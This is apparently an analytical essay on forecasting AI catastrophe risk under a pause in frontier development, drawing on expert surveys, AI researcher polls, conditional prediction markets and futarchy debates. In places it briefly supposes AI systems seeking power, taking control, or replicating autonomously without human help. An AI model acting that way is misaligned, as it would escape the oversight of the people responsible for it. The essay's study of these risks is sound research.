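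Optimists and pessimists agreed more about speed itself. Both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would go as far as killing 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules first.

A forecaster who expects a bad accident in 2033 to lead to strict rules has already included something like a pause in the forecast for rapid progress. Anyone who uses the 10% by 2100 as the risk without a pause would therefore underestimate that risk, perhaps by a lot. The size of the error depends on how likely the forecaster thought the rules were and how well they would work.

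The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected a later date thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

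### Outcomes that the 10% threshold misses

The rest of the wave covered harms that would not count as a catastrophe by death toll but might be, or lead to, an existential catastrophe. China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, by the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected the count to stay at about two until 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. The argument was that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Many definitions of existential catastrophe would include a permanent AI-equipped dictatorship, but a forecast based on the death toll would leave it out.

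The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime as reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The forecasts for 2026, in the first row, differ by $6 billion depending on the scenario for AI in 2030, even though almost half of that year's crime had already happened when the survey closed in June 2026. AI progress after 2026 cannot cause fraud in 2026. Faster progress in the second half of 2026 could explain some of the gap, but the more natural explanation is that forecasters treated rapid progress by 2030 as evidence that AI is already further along, and more useful to criminals, than it appears.

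The same thing presumably happened with the catastrophe question, though it is harder to see there. Part of the eight-point gap by 2100 is caused by the speed of progress, which a pause could remove, and part comes from what forecasters infer about AI when they learn that progress was fast, which a pause could not remove.

### Why slow progress is not a pause

The earlier example of a usable question supposed a worldwide ban on training more capable models from the start of 2028 through 2032. LEAP's slow scenario differs from that ban, so forecasts made for the scenario would be misleading in some respects if applied to the ban.

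| | LEAP's slow scenario | Five-year worldwide ban | Slow figure, used for the ban, is likely to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds AI back | Anything: weak methods, scarce chips, lost funding, rules | A rule, while the methods may still be there to use | Too low |
| Enforcement | None needed | Inspectors everywhere, and a chance of secret projects | Too low |
| AI in 2030 | A capable assistant | Whatever developers had built by the end of 2027 | Too low, if that is more than an assistant |
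| Use of the time | Nobody knows in advance that progress will be slow | Researchers and governments know they have five years | Too high, if they use it well |
| After 2030 | Progress may speed up or not | The ban ends on a fixed date, perhaps with unused chips waiting | Could be either |

Most of these suggest that a ban would be more dangerous than the slow world, so 0.08%, 1% and 2% are poor estimates of the risk under a pause. A ban could still be a good idea, because it should be compared with the same world without a ban, which may be the rapid world or worse.

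The third row has become more important since the survey. *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste, roughly the judgement of which experiments are worth running. It scored them with a "compute multiplier", which treats better judgement as equivalent to extra computing power. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), above the expert baseline. The scores had doubled every three months since December 2025.

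The paper gives reasons why this could overstate or understate progress. The tasks have quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, which real research often lacks. But the model cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts, so spending the same amount on it might have raised its score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports evidence of progress. In Anthropic's comparisons of AI research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. The company's researchers also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though this is probably an exaggeration, according to the paper.

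A system that chooses better experiments than an expert on short, checkable tasks is arguably still "merely a capable assistant" if its job is to help people who decide what to study. But a halt that began now would freeze AI at a level where that description is at least debatable, and in the slow scenario it still fits at the end of 2030, after four more years of development. If today's systems already exceed the description, a pause can't produce that scenario, because it would have to make AI less capable than it is now.

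How much this raises the risk under a pause depends on the danger in question. If the main concern is AI systems taking control, a freeze at today's level may still be nearly as safe as the slow-progress scenario. But if it is cyberattacks or biological weapons, existing models already pose much of the danger, and the forecast of 0.08% by 2030 is probably too low for any pause that leaves those models in use.

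The figures also need a correction for the chance that progress would have been slow anyway. A pause can replace a rapid world with a slower one only if the world would otherwise have been rapid. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 8-point gap by 2100 and thinks that without a pause there is a 25% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Then even a pause that reproduced the slow world perfectly would remove no more than 2 points of risk through that route:

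25% × (10% − 2%) = 2 points.

If half of the gap comes from what forecasters infer rather than from speed, the estimated benefit of a pause is 1 point. This leaves out any further risk that a pause might remove from worlds with moderate progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is nearly certain, as many people at the leading companies now do, would estimate a benefit of almost 8 points before correcting for what forecasters infer. The panel's numbers may therefore support a large benefit or a small one, depending on how likely the reader thinks rapid progress is.

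### Assuming advanced AI by 2070

When the organisers of the 2022 tournament told superforecasters to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction.

This comparison is between a forecast that assumes advanced AI by 2070 and an overall forecast, whereas LEAP compared forecasts under two different assumptions. The overall forecast already includes the risk from worlds where advanced AI arrives by 2070. If the overall extinction risk is u, and assuming advanced AI by 2070 raises it to 4u, then a forecaster who gives that arrival a probability of p must put the overall risk at or above p × 4u, so p can't be more than 25%. If p is 10%, those worlds contribute 0.4u and the other 90% contribute 0.6u, which makes the risk in the other worlds about two-thirds of u. That forecaster would consider extinction six times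 as likely with advanced AI by 2070 as without it.

Six is not far from LEAP's five, though I wouldn't want to lean on the resemblance.

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the risk of extinction under a supposition about a date almost fifty years away. Both results show that the forecasters who worry least about AI do so partly because they doubt it will arrive soon.

That doubt has weakened. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2047 as the median year if they do. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2047, on a demanding definition. Forecasts that followed the pattern above in 2022 implied at most a 25% chance of advanced AI by 2070. If superforecasters' views on the risk of extinction given advanced AI had not changed since then, their overall forecast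 should now be at least 1.6 times as high (40% of 4u). The panels and definitions differ, so this is a consistency check rather than an estimate.

### What slow progress would cost

The next LEAP wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, again used slow and rapid scenarios but asked about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results, which give some indication of the benefits that a pause could delay or forgo.

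| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 years now) | 85 years | 95 years |

Under rapid AI progress, growth in the advanced economies would reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent trend. For developing countries, the median expert expected close to 6%, not much above the 4.4% in 2025. Many forecasters doubted that such gains would change life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 regardless of how fast AI progressed.

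The two waves can be roughly compared by expected deaths. The 8-point gap in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths by 2100. The gap in deaths from the three diseases is 1.15 million a year in 2050, and would total about 58 million if it stayed at that size until 2100.

Neither total is close to complete. The three diseases account for only a small part of the benefit implied by a ten-year gain in life expectancy, even if only Americans gained it. A catastrophe could kill far more than 10% of people, and readers who care about future generations would count extinction as a much larger loss. The totals' similar size is still striking, because arguments about a pause often treat one side as negligible. Both totals are also limited because they compare forecasts that assume fast or slow AI progress, rather than forecasts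 that assume a particular policy. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about these diseases in the near term, since poverty and poor health systems keep deaths high. A pause that left existing models in use would also preserve some of the benefit.

### Which speed researchers prefer

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them more directly which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*, about 35% preferred slower progress, about as many preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. Three times as many respondents chose "much faster"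 (15.6%) as chose "much slower".

AI Impacts repeated the question in a later edition of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, before almost all the AI developments now in the news. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports the results.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
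|---|---|---|
| Prefer faster progress | About 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer slower progress | About 35% | 34% |
| Of whom "much slower" | About 5% | 9% |
| Median risk of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 10% |

Only the last two rows changed. The median researcher's estimate of the risk doubled in a little over a year, while the share who wanted slower progress stayed the same. The rise in "much slower" must have come from people who already wanted slower progress, or from equal numbers of people joining and leaving that group.

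In the 2024 edition, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 34% chose slower progress. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who saw a risk that large (17% of the sample) didn't choose slower progress.

Respondents' views on risk and the pace of progress were not necessarily inconsistent. A researcher might put the risk at 10% and think that slower progress wouldn't lower it, or would give someone worse the lead. Another might think that slower progress would lower the risk by one percentage point, but that this isn't worth the lost medical progress. A third might put the risk at 1% and want slower progress because of jobs or disinformation. In the 2024 edition of the survey, 83% of respondents rated AI making false information easier to spread as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

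A preference therefore can't be turned into a forecast of risk under a pause. It shows which speed a person favors after weighing everything they care about, but not how strongly. It doesn't show whether they think faster progress raises or lowers risk, since a person who prefers faster progress may agree that it is more dangerous. A preference for slower progress also isn't support for a ban, because the question supposes a change in speed without mentioning a ban. The answers support the narrower claim that, as of late 2024, published AI researchers had no consensus for slowing down or speeding up.

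AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 of them. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the sample came.

Opinion may have shifted since. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If both reports describe the same survey, the difference between the two figures is the respondents who wanted development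 to stop.

The rise from 34% to 40% may not reflect a real change, because the sample of 103 is small and AI Impacts asked a different question from "should companies slow down?" The Cybernews survey also illustrates how loosely perceived danger and preference are related. In that survey, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system might pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good.

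## Conditional prediction markets on AI catastrophe

A prediction market on the probability of catastrophe given a pause in AI development could be a useful check on the survey panels, because traders, unlike survey respondents, stand to lose something by answering carelessly. None of the main platforms appears to have such a market. The closest ones are conditional on something other than a pause or forecast the probability of a pause given catastrophe, and most have few traders.

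### How a price becomes a conditional probability

Suppose a platform opens a market on whether AI will have made humanity extinct by the end of 2046 if governments impose a worldwide five-year halt to frontier training. Traders buy YES or NO shares, and one of each together cost 100 mana, the play money used on the site Manifold. Say a YES share currently costs 15 mana and a NO share 85.

| By the end of 2046 | YES share bought for 15 | NO share bought for 85 |
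|---|---|---|
| No halt | Refund of 15 | Refund of 85 |
| Halt and extinction | Pays 100 | Pays nothing |
| Halt and no extinction | Pays nothing | Pays 100 |

Traders win or lose only if the halt happens. Let c be the chance of a halt, q a trader's estimate of the risk under it, and p the price of a YES share divided by 100. The expected gain from a YES share is then

100 × c × (q − p).

The expected profit is zero when p equals q, whatever c is. Traders buy YES if they think the risk is higher than the price implies and NO if they think it is lower, so a price of 15 should mean a 15% risk of extinction given a halt. The chance of a halt does not affect the fair price, but it affects how much traders can expect to earn by correcting a wrong price.

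### Why wrong prices survive

If a trader puts the risk under the halt at 10%, a NO share that costs 85 mana is worth 90 to them if the halt happens. If the halt has a 5% chance, the expected gain is 0.05 × 5, or 0.25 mana. That is about 0.3% of the stake, after a wait of twenty years.

Almost any other investment is better. Even if a trader who is sure that the right answer is 10% could earn only 1% a year elsewhere, they would have a financial reason to buy YES only when its price is below about 2%, and to buy NO only when the YES price is above about 83%.

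The unlikely condition doesn't push the price up or down, but mostly leaves it where the last keen trader set it. When the true risk is small, the long wait for resolution makes the price more likely to stay too high than too low, because traders have to buy expensive NO shares to correct an overestimate but only cheap YES shares to correct an underestimate.

Extinction would leave nobody alive to collect on a YES share, which pushes the price the other way. A trader who cares only about winnings should treat YES as worthless and NO as a sure 100 if the halt happens. That would drive the price towards zero however dangerous AI is. On Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct*, a trader noted an exception. The rules concern biological humans, so YES holders could still collect if everyone had been uploaded to computers. The downward push would be much weaker for a catastrophe that kills just over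 10% of people, because most traders would survive.

One bias pushes prices up and another pushes them down, so a reader can't tell which way to adjust a price. Scrooge McDuck concludes in a LessWrong post, *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, that Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls".

Such a price can be cheap to move. In 2024, for example, a Manifold market gave Kamala Harris's chance of winning the US presidency with each possible running mate. The LessWrong post *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets and love* reports that after the price for Gretchen Whitmer had fallen to 38%, its author spent 140 mana, worth 14 to 20 cents, to raise it to 44%, Harris's overall chance. Manifold's politics newsletter then cited the price as evidence for Whitmer. Because Whitmer was not going to be chosen, the author expected to lose only about 3 mana, in fees. At that rate,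 the fee on the 85-mana trade above would be about 1.8 mana, seven times that trade's expected gain.

Using real money doesn't necessarily make conditional markets more reliable. A commenter on the post recalled that in 2016, on the heavily traded exchange Betfair, candidates with less than about a 10% chance of nomination had implied chances of winning if nominated that were scattered between 0 and 100%. The newsletter's writer apologised in the same thread, but thought conditional markets could be useful when the condition has more than a 25% chance and the link between condition and outcome is fairly clean. Few people would put the chance of a worldwide halt to AI training above 25%.

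### Manifold's market on human extinction

A market on extinction, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, comes closest to the form a pause market would need. It uses the 2022 tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors. Its conditions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, which looked for questions whose answers would change experts' minds about AI risk. These were the prices in May 2026:

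| Condition | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| An AI system is shut down for power-seeking before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| The response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

None of the conditions is a pause. The revenue condition only loosely measures fast progress, and the shutdown condition covers a single system. The higher forecast risk after a shutdown doesn't show that shutdowns are harmful, because a system that needed shutting down would itself be a sign of danger.

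The prices are also hard to reconcile with one another. The overall risk must lie between the two figures in each of the first three rows, so it is at most 13% according to the revenue row and at least 13% according to the shutdown row. Rounding aside, both can be right only if the risk is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and no AI system will ever be shut down for seeking power. This test doesn't apply to the bottom row because both of its figures assume a catastrophe.

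This is probably because only two people had traded, for a total of 230 mana. The 45% and 13% therefore reflect the opinions of at most two people. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) asks the same question without conditions on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of buying shares. In October 2025 the forecast from 76 people was 2%, lower than all eight of Manifold's figures.

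Manifold doesn't guarantee refunds either. According to its FAQ, only moderators or staff can cancel a market, and users shouldn't create markets that rely on cancellation.

### Why is humanity still alive in 2035?

Another Manifold market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, mentions a pause directly, but with the condition and the outcome swapped. It offers four answers and cancels all trades if humanity is extinct.

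| Answer | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective international moratorium | 15% | 17% |
| AI winter (progress stalls without a moratorium) | 42% | 33% |
| Benign superintelligence | 30% | 27% |
| Other | 13% | 23% |

The 17% is roughly P(moratorium | survival). Someone deciding whether to support a moratorium wants P(survival | moratorium). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(survival | moratorium) = P(moratorium | survival) × P(survival) / P(moratorium).

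The market provides only the first term on the right. The other two have to come from elsewhere, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the overall chance of survival to 2035 is 70%, the chance of both survival and a moratorium is 17% × 70%, or 11.9%.

| Overall chance of a moratorium | Survival with a moratorium | Survival without one |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 95% | 66% |
| 17% | 70% | 70% |
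| 25% | 48% | 77% |

The same market price is consistent with a moratorium that looks very protective or one that looks dangerous, depending on the overall chance of a moratorium. Survival is more likely with a moratorium only if that chance is below 17%. But someone who accepts the market's 17% and thinks a moratorium has only a 3% chance must put the overall chance of survival at 18% or less (3% divided by 17%).

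The market's rules make matters worse. Its creator will choose the "primary reason" for survival, so a moratorium that happened but made little difference wouldn't count. If "moratorium" means one that saved humanity, the probability of survival given a moratorium is 100% by definition, which is uninformative. Applying Bayes' rule properly would require a market on whether a moratorium was in force, regardless of what else helped humanity survive.

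The creator also interprets the other answers broadly. "AI winter" wins if people are alive, superintelligence doesn't yet exist and there is no serious political restraint on AI, even if superintelligence still looks possible. "Benign superintelligence" wins even if the system is malign and has killed many people, provided the species survives. An outcome that counts as survival in this market could therefore still be a catastrophe by the 10% threshold. "Other" rose by ten points between the two dates in the table, though Manifold recorded only one more trader and 121 more mana of trading.

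A much larger market on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, has the same reversed form. In February 2026 it had 593 traders and about 370,000 mana of trading. One of the leading answers, at 18%, was that the technology develops slowly and gradually enough for safety work to keep up. This answer describes slow progress rather than a pause. An outcome counts as "okay" only if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best possible future could have achieved, with no death or other awful fate for existing humans. The market closes in 2200.

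### The missing market

Metaculus has the right format for a pause question. Users choose a "parent" question as the condition and a "child" question as the outcome, and forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no (Metaculus, *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). The site scores only the forecast whose condition came true. Forecasters don't tie up money, but they still have little reason to think hard about a forecast that the site will probably never score.

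Metaculus has run conditional forecasts on a training pause, but with the pause as the outcome rather than the condition. For its *Conditional Cup* (2023), 28 people forecast whether a developer would pause training because of a dangerous capability. They gave 3% if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, surviving and spreading without human help) before 2025, and 1% if none did. No model passed and no such pause followed, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast and resolved the other as no. The closest Metaculus question on extinction, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), is conditional on AGI and had a forecast of 2% from 142 people.

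Elsewhere, pauses and catastrophes have separate markets. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a Manifold market on an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033, and Kalshi's market on a lab pause doesn't involve a catastrophe. Separate prices don't determine the risk of catastrophe given a pause. If a moratorium has a 5% chance and extinction a 20% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 5%, so the risk of extinction given a moratorium could be anything from 0 to 100%.

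Commercial platforms have little reason to offer these markets. Scott Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten column *Mantic Monday* that the problems with long-horizon and conditional markets may be solvable, but that platforms can make a fortune from sports betting without solving them. Disaster markets may also embarrass a platform. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket removed a market on a nuclear detonation within hours, after close to a million dollars of trading. Demand was high, though that market had a near deadline and no condition.

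### Proposed remedies

Commenters on the LessWrong post about the Harris market suggested removing the refund by trading the combined events and calculating the conditional probability from their prices. For the hypothetical halt, the outcomes would be no halt, halt and extinction, and halt without extinction. Halt without extinction would cost 4.25 mana at the market's 15% risk (5% × 85) and would be worth 4.5 to the trader who believes the risk is 10%. The expected gain is still 0.25 mana, but the stake falls from 85 mana to 4.25, so the return rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

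Six per cent over twenty years is still a poor return. The share on halt and extinction would also be priced at only 0.5 mana if the risk under the halt were 10%, and 0.75 mana if it were 15%. One commenter objected that returns that small are hard to tell apart from the interest a trader could earn elsewhere. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem that dead traders can't collect their winnings.

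Manifold users have proposed something similar called N/A shares, which would pay out when a condition fails and could be bought or sold separately. In September 2025, Manifold traders gave the site a 5% chance of adopting them by the end of the year. Another commenter suggested letting people use the same stake in every branch of a conditional market, since all but one will end in a refund. That would cost the platform nothing, and it would suit a pause well because there are only two branches. Anyone already trading on the other branch could then trade on the one with a 5% chance without tying up extra money.

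A funder can also subsidise a market by adding to its liquidity pool, the money available for traders to win. This makes the price harder to manipulate and lets an informed trader bet more before it moves. But a larger pool does not raise the return on each mana staked, so a trade that earns 0.3% in twenty years is still not worthwhile. Manifold's interest-free loans address the long wait for a payout by letting traders borrow against their positions, but they are available only in markets with more than 10 traders, and the market built on the institute's questions had two.

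Markets on nearer-term outcomes solve more of the problem. A market on whether AI causes a disaster killing 100,000 people by 2030 could pay the winners on either side fairly soon, if the pause were also near. But its result is hard to convert into a risk of catastrophe. Scrooge McDuck starts from the observation that the largest plagues, wars and financial crises are disproportionately worse than mid-sized ones, a pattern known as a power law. If disasters become rarer in proportion to their size, one that kills 800 million people is 8,000 times rarer than one that kills 100,000. If they become rarer in proportion to the square root of their size, it is only about 90 times rarer. A pause might also change this pattern, for example by preventing takeover by future systems while leaving today's models available for terrorism.

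Survivors can also settle a market by judging the risk in hindsight. One such market, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, is due to be settled by a poll in 2100 of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences. The poll will ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. Both sides can collect if the experts are alive, which largely removes the extinction problem. Traders still have to wait until 2100, and one commenter asked how the market should resolve if its creator is dead by then. The price is also a forecast of what the surviving experts will believe, and knowing that humanity survived may lead them to underestimate how close it came to catastrophe.

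Play money lets anyone open a market on a pause and extinction without a commercial exchange's approval, but it also makes the price cheap to distort, as the 14 to 20 cents spent on Whitmer showed.

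## Separating the effect of a pause from the circumstances that bring it about

Pauses tend to happen in worlds that were already more dangerous, or safer, than others, so forecasts with and without a pause can differ even if the pause itself has no effect. This part of the difference is called the selection effect. It biases estimates of a pause's effect from both surveys and prediction markets, and adding more forecasters or more money won't remove it.

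Two forecasts from the 2023 AI Pathways workshop show how the effect of a pause can be confused with the circumstances that bring it about. According to Metaculus, participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Their usual reason was that a "warning shot" could win support for policies that politicians would not otherwise consider. If that is right, someone who learns that the limits exist should think it more likely that a catastrophe has happened. A forecast of the risk given limits should therefore include the danger that such a catastrophe would reveal.

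### A helpful limit that looks harmful

This example assumes a 50% chance of a disaster and uses the workshop's figures for the chance of limits. The other numbers are invented, including the assumption that limits cut the risk of a later catastrophe by a quarter in every world.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of limits in it | 30% | 10% |
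| Risk without limits | 20% | 5% |
| Risk with limits | 15% | 3.75% |

The overall chance of limits is 20%, and in three-quarters of the worlds that have them (15 of the 20 points) a disaster came first. Of the worlds without limits, only 43.75% have had a disaster (35 points of 80). The two conditional forecasts are therefore

P(C|limits) = 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 3.75% = 12.2%

P(C|no limits) = 0.4375 × 20% + 0.5625 × 5% = 11.6%.

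The limits help in every world, yet the forecasts make them look slightly harmful. Both figures are correct answers to the question the forecaster was asked.

Measuring the effect of the limits requires keeping the chance of a disaster at 50% with and without them. The risk of catastrophe if somebody imposes the limits regardless of circumstances, written P(C|do(limits)), is 9.4%. If somebody rules them out, the risk is 12.5%, so the limits reduce it by 3.1 percentage points.

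The worlds that get limits would have had a risk of 16.25% without them, 4.7 points above the 11.6% of the other worlds. Limits lower that risk by 4.1 points, so it is still higher than in the other worlds. With these numbers, limits would have to cut the risk by more than 29% before the forecasts showed any benefit.

The distortion shrinks as forecasters become more confident that the disaster will happen. The workshop gave a moderate catastrophe by 2030 an 80% chance, and using 80% instead of 50% in the example gives forecasts of 14.13% with limits and 16.35% without. The forecast is now correctly lower with limits, but only by 2.2 points, when the true reduction is 4.25. If everyone were certain of the disaster, forecasters would learn nothing from the adoption of limits, and the distortion would vanish.

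The company pauses of 2026 probably followed the same pattern on a small scale. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had paused in August would have had good reason to think its models were more dangerous than before, even though the pause itself is very unlikely to have made them so.

### A useless limit that looks helpful

The selection effect can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose that good international coordination is 50% likely, and that limits are 30% likely with it and 10% likely without it. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with good coordination and 20% without it, whether or not there are limits. The risk is then about 9% if there are limits and 13% if there are none, even though the limits have no effect on it.

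P(C|limits) = 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%

P(C|no limits) = 0.4375 × 5% + 0.5625 × 20% = 13.4%

A policy that does nothing appears to cut the risk by 35%. The true figure is 12.5% whether or not anyone imposes limits.

Forecasts about a treaty are especially likely to mix the effect of a pause with the effect of the circumstances that produce it. A forecast that assumes the United States and China have agreed to something like Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, also assumes that the two governments are able to agree. Such governments might well handle AI better even if the deal fell through, so this ability could account for some of the difference in risk between Plan A and its alternatives. A worldwide halt could also follow both a disaster, which would make the halt look less effective, and good diplomacy, which would make it look more effective. There is no reason to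 expect these two biases to cancel out.

### Choosing policies by conditional prices

The fullest argument about this problem concerns markets. Since the 1990s, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed that governments choose policies by comparing conditional market prices, a system he calls futarchy. In *Futarchy* he argues that governments keep adopting policies that well-informed people had good reason to oppose beforehand, but that putting those people in charge wouldn't work because they might act in their own interest. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) instead has voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact, and speculators say which policies they expect to raise it.

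The price in one market would estimate some measure of welfare if a pause happens, the price in another would estimate the same measure if it doesn't, and the government would adopt the pause if the first price were higher. Engineers at competing companies have much of the existing knowledge about the danger of AI, while diplomats and intelligence analysts have much of the knowledge about whether a pause would hold. The markets are attractive because they would pay people to reveal this knowledge, which no committee has in full.

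Hanson saw this difficulty early. The slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* compare the market price of war if the United States moves troops with the price if it doesn't, and list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

The blogger Dynomight thinks the problem is much worse than Hanson allows. One example in Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* is a treaty to reduce carbon emissions that has no effect. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, a market will correctly give rising emissions a higher probability with the treaty than without it. The essay also describes a play-money market from 2022 that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, while related prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the prices probably did reflect the risk of aircraft clashing, but points out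 that a no-fly zone would also have shown NATO's leaders to be more aggressive than people thought. The prices can't separate the danger created by the no-fly zone from what declaring it would reveal about NATO's leaders.

Dynomight's later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares conditional prices to observational statistics in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps a little at most. On this view, conditional prices are worth having as one piece of evidence, to be treated with suspicion. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had already described an election in which a society that followed conditional prices would make the wrong choice.

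So far the objection seems to me arithmetically undeniable, since the two examples about limits are instances of it. The dispute is over whether a well-designed market can avoid it.

### Letting the market decide

Hanson's first answer is to let the market decide, so that a halt can't reveal anything that officials know and traders don't. Dynomight replies with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and traders think there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. The organiser flips whichever coin's contracts have the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

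Coin A is the better choice, but a sensible trader will pay more for coin B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will drop and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, its price will rise and the trader will profit. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to Hanson's reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were right.

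A prediction market conditional on a halt could easily overstate the halt's expected benefit. Suppose governments will test their inspection methods during the talks and go ahead only if the tests succeed. Traders who bet before the tests will price the halt as though it were already known to be enforceable, because they get their money back if the tests fail and the halt is called off.

A commenter under Dynomight's essay thinks conditional prices become more reliable when an option looks likely to win, because a trader who pushes its price high enough for it to be chosen may not get a refund. The commenter's example is a cancer treatment, cutting off the left leg, that is right for one patient in a hundred. Its price can stay misleadingly high while everyone expects a refund, but traders would sell if it were about to be chosen. If the commenter is right, conditional prices are least reliable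 for unlikely options, and a worldwide halt is very unlikely.

Hanson accepts that both the coin market and a harder version of it give badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then somebody decides. He proposes holding a market just before each moment when somebody could make a decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he also recommends letting decision-makers trade and measuring prices over a short, announced period.

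These conditions are hard to meet for AI. Kalshi bars the staff of the leading companies from its market on lab pauses, so an exchange would have to drop that rule, and officials would have to trade on secret reports. Talks on a halt would take years, and an accident in that time could change the situation completely within a week. If a new market opened each month, the decision would nearly always be to wait, and bets conditional on a halt would be refunded.

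Hanson also argues that the bias rarely makes prices favour the wrong decision. He imagines a board that knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range. In one of his cases, prices favour keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss, but in most of the others they don't. The bias is therefore less of a concern when a decision depends only on which price is higher. The cost-benefit test for a pause depends on how much the pause reduces risk, and in the example with an 80% chance of disaster, the forecasts correctly showed a reduction but put it at about half its true size.

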